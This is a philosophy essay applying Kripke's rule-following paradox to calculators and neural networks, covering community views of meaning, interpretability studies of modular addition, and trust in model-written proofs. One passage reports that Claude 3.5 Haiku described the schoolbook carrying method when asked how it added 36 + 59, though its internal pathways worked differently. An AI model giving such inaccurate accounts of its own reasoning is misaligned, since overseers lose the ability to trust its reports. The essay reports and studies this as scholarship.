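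A functionalist can instead appeal to an abstract program, such as a Turing machine, whose memory has no limit. Kripke says we should call this a Turing program, since it isn't hardware. But any hardware that runs it will have gears that stick or components that melt, and will eventually stop for good. Burgess illustrates the problem with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers when both are below some enormous N and gives 0 otherwise. If N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, everything a pocket calculator ever displays will fit both multiplication and nultiplication.

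To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, so whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on which program it is supposed to run. This is Kripke's reply to the suggestion that the calculator would always give the product if it never ran out of memory or malfunctioned, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the whole discussion. We might learn from physics that a machine is malfunctioning *as an implementation of multiplication*, but not that multiplication is the program to judge it by. Buechner (2012) develops Kripke's argument at length in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. If the machine is computing some other function, what looks like a breakdown may be its normal working. A commenter on Feser's post gave the example of a fuse, which is doing its job when it burns out.

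Other readers of the post, including a former programmer, replied that anyone could tell an adding machine from a quadding one by examining its circuits. They are right about Kripke's original quus. A machine that gives 5 whenever a number reaches 57 must contain something that responds differently at 57, and an engineer could look for it. But the circuits don't settle cases at the machine's limits. Suppose a processor stores numbers as eight binary digits, so it can hold nothing above 255, and discards any extra digits. For 200 + 100 it gives 44, which is 300 − 256. It may be adding and have run out of room, or it may be correctly carrying out a different operation, in which numbers start again from 0 after 255. The circuit is the same in both cases, so we consult the manual to find out which operation the designers intended.

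Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of physical computation can avoid Kripke's objection without circularity. Buechner (2018), however, suggests in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* that unless someone solves the problem, we may never know just what computers are.

In practice we rely on the designers' intentions to decide what a calculator computes. A calculator that fell from the sky would have no designers, and neither does the brain, unless a god made it and has told us what it is for. Buechner argues that natural selection can't take the designer's place, because for any program it might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. Even for an ordinary calculator, appealing to the designer doesn't answer the sceptic, who can then ask what makes it true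 that the designer meant addition.

### Machines that learned

The finitude problem applies to a language model because its context has a maximum length. A version of quodus ponens with its limit set just above that length would agree with modus ponens on every argument the model could take in.

Physical breakdown is less of a problem for a network than for a brain. Because the weights are a list of numbers, developers can run a copy on other hardware to find out whether a faulty chip caused a strange answer. This gives "malfunction" a clear meaning relative to the weights, but it doesn't show whether the weights themselves embody addition. If a network reliably answers 28 to 19 + 19 on sound hardware, it has correctly carried out the calculation that its weights specify. Tucker (2018), in *Miscomputation*, holds that a theory of computation must explain how a system can compute wrongly,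 as opposed to failing because its battery has broken. According to Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it. The network has made a mistake if we describe it as an adding machine, but not if we describe it as a calculation with those weights.

The appeal to designers applies only partly to neural networks. The developers may well intend the network to add, which gives customers a reason to complain about 28. But their intention doesn't show that the network was following the rule for addition and slipped, just as an employer's wish that a clerk add doesn't settle what the clerk is doing. The developers chose examples and a way of scoring the answers, not a method of adding. Two rules that agree on every example get the same score, so training has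 the weakness Buechner finds in natural selection. In this respect a trained network is closer to the brain than to the calculator, although evidence about its circuits may rule out some rival rules.

The replies to the error problem also apply differently to networks. Warren's notion of normal situations would need a new definition, because drink and exhaustion have no obvious counterpart in a network. Jackman's holism transfers more easily. If the network changes 28 to 38 when someone asks it to check, and can explain that it forgot to carry, its other dispositions count in favour of addition, as Smith's did.

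### Refusing to reduce meaning to anything else

Some philosophers conclude that the sceptic was wrong to expect an explanation of meaning in other terms. They say it is simply a basic fact that the student meant addition. Kripke called this answer desperate because it leaves the nature of the state of meaning addition "completely mysterious". He also found it hard to see how any state of a finite mind could be immune to a quus-like interpretation.

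Boghossian thinks Kripke hasn't shown that there is anything wrong with irreducible facts about the contents of thoughts, though he finds such facts implausible for words. He uses the finitude problem to argue that if what someone means is determinate, facts that don't involve meaning can't settle it. John McDowell rejects the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before anything can accord with it, and holds that the paradox never arises without this assumption. Barry Stroud thinks the sceptic demands something impossible: facts that could get us into language and that we could recognise without already understanding a language. Miller and Sultanescu reply that we can still ask what makes one answer correct and another incorrect, even if we give up the demand for instructions.

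Even if the non-reductive answer is true, it helps little with unfamiliar cases. We already credit the student with meaning addition, so we can take that fact as basic, but we have no such starting point with the calculator from the sky or a trained network. If Boghossian is right, even a complete description of the network's weights and dispositions wouldn't settle which rule it follows, or whether it follows any. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, stopped looking for a fact about the individual and turned to the community in which people credit one another with meaning addition.

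## The view that a shared practice fixes the rule

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody ever means anything "insane and intolerable", and he offered a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf to avoid it. He conceded to the sceptic that no fact about the student makes it true that she means addition. He asked instead when other people are entitled to say that she does, and how saying it is useful to them. Kripke compared this with David Hume's view of causation. Hume found nothing in two events, taken by themselves, that makes one the cause of the other, and held that people call the first a cause because events of those kinds regularly go together.

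According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are entitled to say that the student means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. Her wrong answers must also look like slips in a procedure they share, and answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not look like one. If she slips, she has to accept correction. Saying that someone means addition is useful because it helps people judge whom they can deal with. For example, someone buying five apples wants a grocer who counts the same way.

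The sceptical solution accounts for Smith, who always forgets to carry, better than the simple dispositional view did. Other people get 38 for 19 + 19 and can see how she got 28, so they can say that she means addition and is bad at it. Kripke even allows people to say that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, follows rules. When they say this, they take him into their community by applying to him the tests they apply to one another.

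### Whether a community does any better than a person

A community's dispositions are finite too, so everything its members would say fits both addition and some version of quus. The error problem also seems to return. If the correct answer is whatever most people would give, then 28 would be correct if everybody forgot to carry.

Kripke anticipated this, and denies that "the correct answer" means "the answer most people would give". He says that such a definition would be open to some of the same objections as the dispositional view. He is describing the conditions under which people say that someone means addition, not what makes it true. When people correct Smith, they tell her that 28 isn't the sum, and their reason isn't that most people disagree with her.

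This reply is probably not enough. Suppose "she means addition" does something other than state a fact, as "Let's write a fugue!" does when a man called Glenn uses it to express a plan. People can still use such a sentence correctly or incorrectly. Glenn's sentence might be correct whenever he plans to write a fugue, or it might be correct before a certain date if he plans a fugue and after that date if he plans a novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that some fact about Glenn or his community has to determine which standard applies, and the sceptical solution has given up such facts. Treating all statements about meaning as false but useful doesn't help either. They are useful because people follow a norm for making them, and on this theory nobody follows a norm.

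George Wilson reads the sceptical solution as allowing facts about meaning after all, but only ones that are settled over time as people go on using a word. Alexander Miller thinks the sceptic's challenge defeats this version too. The objections are a serious problem for anyone who wants agreement to explain what meaning is, but less of a problem for the more modest claim that people use agreement and correction to tell who is following which rule.

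Whether everyone could be wrong at once may depend on the case. Wittgenstein thought we couldn't all be mistaken about 12 × 12 = 144, although anyone can make a mistake multiplying two ten-digit numbers. William Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, explains that for Wittgenstein no further rule separates the two kinds of case, and people learn the difference by learning to calculate. With colours, a shared mistake is easier to imagine. Whole generations may have failed to see violet when it was in front of them. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, cites a suggestion that human eyes have evolved to become more sensitive to violet, which would explain why painters began to use it only from the 1860s.

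### Commitments that others can hold one to

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, explains meaning by the commitments people hold one another to. On his view, asserting a claim commits a person to it, which includes being ready to give reasons for it. A person is entitled to the claims she has good enough reason to make. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives two of his examples. Someone committed to the claim that a figure is rectangular is also committed to the claim that it is polygonal. A sailor who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to say that a storm is probable, but she may be permitted not to draw that conclusion if the barometer is rising.

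In conversation, people keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. On his view, to infer is to take on a new commitment on the basis of earlier ones, in a way that others can assess. Achilles can therefore reply that by accepting A and B, the Tortoise has already committed himself to Z, whatever he writes in the notebook. Achilles can't make the Tortoise believe Z, but he can hold him to that commitment, and can stop taking his assertions seriously if he won't comply. McHugh and Way also thought that a reasoner commits herself to the claim that her premises support her conclusion. For Brandom, such a commitment exists because people treat one another as having it.

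The sceptic's question also applies to scorekeeping, since a rival way of keeping score could agree with people's own in every case that will ever come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty, quoting Daniel Whiting's complaint that Brandom's speakers produce only "normatively constrained noise- or mark-makings". Brandom gives a good account of how inferring differs from merely having one thought after another, but a weaker account of what makes the rule a person follows addition.

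### Appropriate without a rule

Hannah Ginsborg agrees that we can't explain meaning without mentioning what people ought to say, but she doesn't think this "ought" comes from society. Suppose a child who has heard "2, 4, 6, 8" goes on with "10, 12" and takes this to be how the series ought to continue. She couldn't state the rule "add 2", and may never have thought that there is one. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011), Ginsborg answers Kripke's sceptic by adding this kind of attitude to the student's disposition to say 125. She calls the attitude primitive because someone can have it without first grasping a rule. It is also more basic than having a reason, and therefore more basic than Brandom's commitments and entitlements.

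In *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019), Alexander Miller objects that Ginsborg hasn't solved the finitude problem and that she wrongly denies that speakers' understanding guides their use of a word. Even so, her account fits beginners well, since the child does more than make noises in a regular order but doesn't have the rule in mind.

### How rule-following could have begun

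Pettit imagines creatures much like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to. Many animals reach the first stage. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food will respond to new triangular doors of other colours. Something in the pigeon represents triangles, and a simple robot could represent them too. But neither can attend to triangularity itself, so neither can try to judge correctly whether a door has it.

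The second stage comes with joint action. To hunt with others, a creature must expect its partners to be looking for the same kind of animal. The kind then becomes something it can think about, and it helps to have a word for it, such as "tigroo". But if two hunters disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they may just walk away. Each hunter's only test of whether he is using the word properly is his own inclination, so he can't get it wrong.

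Teaching changes this, because a teacher and a learner assume that they are after the same pattern. If they disagree, at least one of them must have missed something, perhaps because he was too far away or has poor eyesight. The natural way to find out who went wrong is to check what most other people say. Pettit insists that they consult the majority as evidence about the pattern, and that its verdict doesn't make an answer right. He can therefore say that earlier generations were wrong about violet.

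He compares the result to a group of friends crossing a mountain park. None of them could draw or describe the route, but at each landmark they tend to go the right way, and when one strays the others correct him. They needn't think about this all the time. A cowboy riding behind his cattle controls where they go, even if he only sings, provided he would step in when one wandered off. People mostly follow rules by acting from habit until something looks wrong.

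Miller has suggested that the story may be circular, because creatures that teach one another already seem to follow rules. Pettit replies that they need only act as if they were looking for a common pattern, without having thought about it. The story explains how someone can be wrong by a standard other than her own inclination or the majority's, but it doesn't solve the finitude problem.

### Correcting a language model

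Kripke's test is the easiest for a language model to pass, because it concerns only agreement and the response to correction. People can take a model into their community as they do Crusoe. If it usually gives the sum, makes mistakes they recognise as slips, and changes 28 to 38 when someone objects, they have the same grounds for saying that it adds as they have for saying that Smith does. If it occasionally gives a bizarre answer such as 5, their grounds are weaker.

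The other accounts require more of the model than this. Training on human feedback is a kind of correction, since people's judgments change what the model will do later. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that, for artificial agents that developed a signalling code from scratch while learning a task, the reward for success supplies a practice in which signals are correct or incorrect. But grain rewards the pigeon in the same way, and on Pettit's view the pigeon pecks at the right doors without following a rule. To do more than the pigeon does, the agents would have to treat disagreement as a sign that one of them had made a mistake, and they could earn the reward without doing that.

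After training, the model is tested on benchmarks and used in conversation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A pupil, by contrast, can dispute the answer key and sometimes get it changed. In conversation, a user can correct the model and the model can argue back. The model can use the correction while it remains in the context, but the weights don't change, so the next conversation usually starts without it, unless the developer stores notes or trains on the exchange.

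*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses Brandom's ideas to argue that models don't take part in the practice at all. They produce candidate moves, and people decide what standing the moves have, because models don't keep score. This seems too strong for a single conversation, where a model can point out that a user has contradicted something he granted earlier. The argument is better when it rests on accountability. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how readers build on assertions that are stronger than the speaker's evidence, while nobody holds the speaker to account. A colleague who repeatedly made such assertions would lose people's trust and would have a reason to be more careful. When people stop trusting a model, its developer has that reason, rather than the model itself.

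An experiment in *Reading the Room* (2026) bears on whether models can tell a norm from a habit. In one invented community, the norm was to include a certain symbol in every response, but members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One model's description of the norm required all four. The better a model followed the real norm, the more it copied the irrelevant habits, and many models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Methods that directed attention to what the community sanctioned reduced the copying but didn't end it. Brandom distinguishes norms from habits by what people sanction, so these results are evidence that the models were picking up regularities.

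Models may still change the norms that people follow. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes that people correcting one another by a machine-made turn of phrase is one sign that it has become a norm. If editors began changing their colleagues' sentences to match the phrasing that models tend to produce, they would be enforcing a new norm.

### What is right and what seems right

Wittgenstein argued in section 202 of the *Investigations* that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. He thought the two would be the same if a person could follow a rule privately. Esanu argues in *Scrutinizing the foundations* that language models lose this distinction because they treat their own output as evidence. Esanu draws on 2021 work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

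Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Now the model has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1, and its choice goes into the record alongside the expert's. If it reads that choice as it would read one of the expert's, it will be certain that the prize is in box 1. Writing a for "box 1 is the one opened" and do(a) for the model's opening it by its own choice, we have:

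- P(prize in box 1 | a) = 1
- P(prize in box 1 | do(a)) = 1/2

The model errs by using the first probability where it needs the second. A language model risks the same error whenever it writes a word and then continues from it, because its own words enter the context in the same form as everyone else's. After writing a doubtful name, it may continue as if a well-informed author had written it. Esanu's example is a reading list from ChatGPT that gives Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. If developers then train new models on such text, the errors reinforce themselves. Esanu calls the resulting systematic drift from human usage a private language in a weak sense, and holds that human feedback only partly prevents it.

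Esanu was writing about GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the argument works best for a model trained only to continue other people's text. As one remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then penalising it when the expert would have acted differently. Training that scores a model on its own answers is at least a step towards this. A model that checks a sum with a calculator program also gets evidence that it didn't write. Without some outside check, a model rereading its answer is like the person in Wittgenstein's comparison who buys a second copy of the morning paper to make sure that the first was true. So a model that conditions on its own output can still distinguish what is right from what seems right, provided that it has something else to check the output against and tends to revise its answer when the check fails.

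### Borrowed standing

If a shared practice fixes the rule, a newcomer doesn't have to fix it again. A child who has only just learned the word "plus" is wrong if she says that 2 plus 3 is 6, because the standard everyone else uses already applies to her word. A language model learned "plus" from the same speakers, and its users take the word in the usual sense and complain when it gives 28 for 19 + 19. On this argument, the shared standard applies to the model too, and the sceptic has no more reason to suspect that its "plus" means quus than that anyone else's does.

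The opposing argument is that the model has been exposed only to traces of the practice. In an example Child takes from Wittgenstein, a judge uses a statute book as a set of rules for sentencing thieves, whereas an anthropologist might use the same wording to describe how a people deals with thieves. Learning to predict text resembles the anthropologist's work. Child also imagines a parrot or a machine that produces "998, 1000, 1002" with no sense that 1004 would have been wrong after 1000, and he denies that it follows the rule "add 2". A chess player does follow rules, even if she can't state them, because she can judge that a particular bishop move isn't allowed.

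A present-day language model is hard to classify using this contrast. It will readily write that 1004 is wrong, or that a bishop can't move like that. But the dispute is about whether such sentences are judgments or only more text of the kind people write when they judge, so the fact that a model produces them can't settle it.

The argument from borrowed standing doesn't settle whether a model follows our rules, because public standards apply even to the output of things that follow no rule. If the parrot says "1004" after "1000", that is the wrong continuation of the series, even though the parrot wasn't trying to continue it. A model's answers can be right or wrong in the same way. The argument from traces is also limited, because it concerns learning from text and doesn't rule out what feedback or later correction might add. As *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using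 a Kripkean Challenge* observes, a practice can fix which answers count as correct without showing what capacity produces them.

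## Whether the mechanism inside a network shows which rule it follows

Kripke's sceptic let the student consult every fact about her past and her mind, and predicted that none would show that she meant addition. Nobody can check this prediction on a student, because nobody can trace how her brain gets from 68 and 57 to 125. With a neural network, researchers have something close to the access the sceptic imagined. They can read every weight, change any part of the network's activity and see the effect on its answers.

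*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, points out that a nine-year-old passes if she can multiply four-digit numbers, and nobody tests her on six-digit by eight-digit problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, could also multiply four-digit numbers, but it got only 69.2 per cent of the six-digit by eight-digit problems right. If the child's working shows a method that applies to numbers of any length, her teacher concludes that she has learned to multiply, even if she makes a few slips. The post suggests that examining the mechanism could serve the same purpose for a network.

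### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small network that had learned addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of these and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training questions right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the others right too.

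According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds in three steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle, as a clock face turns an hour into a position of the hand. It represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It adds the two angles using trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is highest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b modulo 113.

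With only k = 1, this method would be fragile, because an answer one too high would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer one higher would score about −2.

The researchers tested this description by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five improved them. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 hidden units with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy didn't change.

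They could also follow the mechanism as it developed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training questions. Over the next 8,000 the circular mechanism grew. The memorisation then faded because the training method penalised large weights. The network gave the same answers to the training questions throughout, at first from something like a lookup table and later from a shared mechanism. Evans and Davies's test is meant to detect this difference, which those answers alone could not have revealed.

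### One function, several procedures

This network can take only 12,769 different inputs, so anyone with a computer can run it on all of them and record the outputs. The finitude problem therefore doesn't arise in its usual form, because no rival function could match those outputs and differ on an untested input. The network's behaviour settles which function it computes, but not how it computes it.

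Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found more than one procedure among those with perfect accuracy. Some networks added angles, which the paper calls the clock, while others used a procedure based on midpoints, called the pizza. An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line through the centre and 2. So does the midpoint between 12 and 4, and so does the one between 6 and 10, on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, so the sum can be found from the line the midpoint is on.

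The pizza procedure, unlike the clock, has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Numbers that are nearly opposite cause similar trouble. Pizza networks reduce the problem by arranging the numbers in different orders around several circles, so that a pair far apart on one circle may be close together on another. One such network was 91.4 per cent accurate with three circles, but 32.8 per cent accurate when the researchers left it with only one.

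This weakness also lets researchers tell the two procedures apart. In the pizza, the score for the right answer should fall as the inputs get further apart on the circle, whereas in the clock their distance shouldn't matter. For single circles in that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed how different the procedures are, arguing in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both carry out one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every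 group.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found nearly the same structure in both. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account of how their network adds the angles also needs revising, although the network does use the frequencies Nanda and colleagues found.

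Even the circle is less common than it can seem. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But by the strict measure that Zhong and colleagues used, only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

Asking which rule a network follows can therefore mean asking about the function it computes, its general strategy or the particular steps it takes. Kripke's sceptic asks about the function. Students follow the rule for addition whether they start with the tens or the units, and by the same standard a network using the clock follows the same rule as one using the pizza. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would care about the steps, because they define inference by the rule built into the system. McCracken and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues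 partly about which of these levels should be called the "algorithm". But whether any network uses the clock is a question of fact, and experts with access to every weight have given different answers. Examining a network's mechanism gives researchers far better evidence than its answers do, but they still have to interpret what they find.

The sceptic also has a reply that doesn't depend on untested cases. Suppose a network adds hours on a twelve-hour clock, and someone relabels each hour n with the remainder that 2ⁿ leaves when divided by 13. Then 10 + 3 = 1 becomes 10 × 8 = 2, which is correct multiplication modulo 13, and the same holds for every other sum. The same weights would work for either task, so they can't determine whether the network is adding or multiplying. To decide that, we have to look at what people use its inputs and outputs to represent. A language model is harder to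 reinterpret in this way, because it also uses "eight" in counting, dates and prices, and a new interpretation would have to fit all of these.

### Addition in large models

General-purpose language models can be given far more sums than anyone could test. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several of these models do arithmetic. They found a small set of units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. No single step works out the sum, but together the units usually produce the right answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

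Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which traced the step from Dallas to Texas, found something similar for 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had reached the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

A model may really be adding even if its method is described as "heuristics". If it can place the sum somewhere from 88 to 97 and compute the last digit, 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. This is an unusual way to add, but it is as good a procedure as carrying, provided the estimates are close enough. If an estimate were too far out, the answer would be wrong by a multiple of ten.

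The model's explanation describes a correct method, but not the one the model used. It is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached 95, and it shows why a readiness to give the right justification doesn't meet Boghossian's condition. This mismatch concerns sums that the model answers at once. When a model writes out the columns before answering, a carried 1 can affect what comes next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted 5,598 pieces of such written addition, including statements that explicitly add a carry from an earlier column.

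More recent work shows how an intervention can decide between procedures that lead to the same answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so one might expect it to go round the circle from August. But it could also add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February. To find out, the researchers copied part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into another:

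- When they copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".
- When they copied activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14.
- Questions whose sums were 9 and 21 produced different numbers when copied in this way, although both lead to September.

On a circle of twelve, 9 and 21 would be the same point. The model must therefore have added the numbers first and found the month afterwards. Copying activity from months into sums gave the predicted number in just over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. So the account leaves much unexplained. But the researchers also found a group of only 28 units that helps to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which is the kind of common cause that Davies's test requires.

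Davies doubted that neural networks could strictly have such tacit knowledge, but Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can. In her view, the claim that a system tacitly knows a rule is a claim about the causes inside it, so it should let us predict what happens when someone alters them. In one experiment she discusses, researchers edited a model's stored association so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to Berlin instead of Paris. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The experiments with months also meet her demand, since the researchers could predict from the sum which month the model would name.

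They also bear on the error problem. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. The answer is June, since 10 plus 20 is 30, and subtracting two years, or 24 months, leaves 6. When the researchers copied activity from month questions that the model had answered wrongly into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct sum for the month question in 63 per cent of interventions. In many of these cases, then, the model had added correctly but made a mistake when converting the sum into a month. With Smith, who forgets to carry, we could only guess from her other answers where she went wrong.

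Failures on long sums are harder to interpret. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found that models added numbers almost perfectly up to the longest length in their training data, and that accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research often moved the point of collapse but didn't remove it. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule would get worse gradually, as its memory or precision ran out. A sudden failure at the limit of the training lengths looks more like quus.

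Another possible explanation is that a network handles each column correctly but fails to match up the digits that belong in the same column once the numbers are longer than any it was trained on. It would then fail just as suddenly, even though nothing in it corresponded to a clause about length. Barman and colleagues cite work showing that success on longer sums depends strongly on how a network represents positions. Researchers could test this explanation by supplying the right pair of digits inside the network and checking whether it still adds them.

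### What would make an answer a mistake

In *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), Darshil Doshi and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers included, much like putting 3 + 4 = 9 in a list of ordinary sums. They found that a network could memorise the wrong answers and still do perfectly on questions it hadn't seen. They could also identify the units that did the memorising. When they removed these, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers and did better on the uncorrupted questions. With training methods that discourage memorising, networks ignored the wrong answers altogether.

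If the network answers 9 to 3 + 4, we can say either that it follows the rule for addition and a memorised answer interferes, or that it follows a rule with exceptions. The mechanism can show that an answer is an exception without showing whether it is a mistake. The exceptions depend on separate units, and removing those units leaves addition, but this doesn't establish the first description, because a system that forms English past tenses could have the same structure. It could have a general mechanism that adds "-ed" and a memorised exception that gives "went". If someone removed the exception, the system would write "goed", which is more regular but wrong.

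Judging the network by its training objective instead has two problems. Answering 9 scored better than answering 7, which makes 9 correct by this standard, but training methods often penalise large weights too. A network that memorises exceptions may need larger weights, so the full objective can favour one that answers 7. Even without this penalty, matching the training answers provides no standard for questions outside the training data, which are the ones the sceptic asks about.

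The designers' purpose would usually make 9 a mistake, since people who train a network on sums normally want it to add. However, Doshi and colleagues deliberately included the wrong answers to see whether networks would memorise them, so a network that did wasn't failing at anything they had built it to do. Purposes can also be vague about unusual cases.

The norms of a system's users give a more definite answer. Someone using the network as a calculator would call 9 wrong, and readers of English would call "went" right. These norms also cover questions absent from the training data, because people can work out new sums and correct one another. But they apply equally to the parrot's "1004", so they don't show that a network follows a rule. When Llama is asked about months, its users' shared calendar makes June the right answer, and the interventions show where the model's process departs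 from that calendar.

Studying a network's internal mechanism can therefore provide strong evidence that it computes addition rather than quus. If the network uses one mechanism for many sums, that is evidence against a collection of special cases, though not against rival rules that differ from addition only on sums beyond the network's physical limits. But Kripke also asked why one should answer 125. Answering that requires a standard of correctness, and for neural networks the best candidate comes from their users.

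### Trusting a proof that a model has written

Mathematicians who use language models face a related problem about what they can know. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, imagine that models have become as reliable at writing proofs as mathematicians could want. Mathematicians would still have checked only finitely many of their outputs. A model might write 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it would write 2 + 2 = 5, and no number of earlier correct outputs would rule this out.

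Tanswell and Berg assume that models follow no rules at all, not even deviant ones like these. A random number generator could happen to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, which fits the rule "add 2", but its next number could be anything. They argue that a model's output so far can't guarantee that it will go on as mathematicians do. Someone who accepts an unchecked proof from a model therefore has at most a very high probability that it is correct. They compare this with the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it almost certain that a number is prime without proving it.

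Tanswell and Berg answer the objection that a human colleague might also start using a deviant concept tomorrow. They say that people have similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows such deviations to be rare and easy to correct. Models have a different background and already make strange, unpredictable mistakes. The argument differs from general scepticism because it applies only where there is a specific reason to expect deviation.

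This makes the argument depend partly on how models behave, which can change. If their strange mistakes became as rare as a colleague's, only the difference in background would remain. Knowing how a model works could then partly make up for that difference. A model that treated line 1,389 as special would have to respond to line numbers in some way, and researchers could look for that response. The shared mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found gives some reason to expect Llama to add the next pair of small numbers the same way it added the last pair. A comparable account of how a model writes a whole proof would be much harder to produce.

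Mathematicians can also check the proof. Tanswell and Berg think this is harder than checking a colleague's work, because a model's mistakes can appear anywhere, even in routine steps, and its writing sounds authoritative. As mistakes become rarer, readers will find it harder to stay alert for them. Proof-checking programs such as Lean don't depend on a reader's attention, but they require a proof in a formal language. If a model translates an ordinary proof into that language, it may misuse a concept.

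That objection is weaker when a mathematician has stated the theorem formally herself. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist whom Tanswell and Berg quote, points out that a model's unreliability doesn't matter here because the program checks the finished proof. If the model had used a deviant concept of addition on line 1,389, the program would reject that line. If a proof passed, the mathematician could trust it without knowing which rule, if any, the model had followed, although she might still not understand why the theorem is true.

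## Rules stated in a prompt and rules embodied in weights

A shop that uses a language model to answer its customers might write in the prompt, "If someone asks for a refund after thirty days, refuse." The model processes this sentence and the customer's message together as context, using the same fixed weights. Like Carroll's Tortoise with premise C, a model could in principle repeat the sentence, agree with it and still grant the refund. Adding "Apply the instruction above whenever its condition holds" would not help, because the model would have to apply that sentence too. A rule in a prompt affects what a model does only if something in the weights already makes it apply rules of that kind.

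Carroll's dialogue doesn't show which rules must be in place before others can be added by stating them. Saul Kripke took up that question in 1974, eight years before he published his book on Wittgenstein.

### The raven in the dark room

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, explain that Kripke was arguing against W. V. Quine, who held that people could revise logic for the same sorts of reasons that lead them to revise a scientific theory. Hilary Putnam had proposed such a revision to suit quantum mechanics. Kripke objected that nobody can simply adopt a logic. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, developed his argument in a 2015 dissertation and named it the adoption problem.

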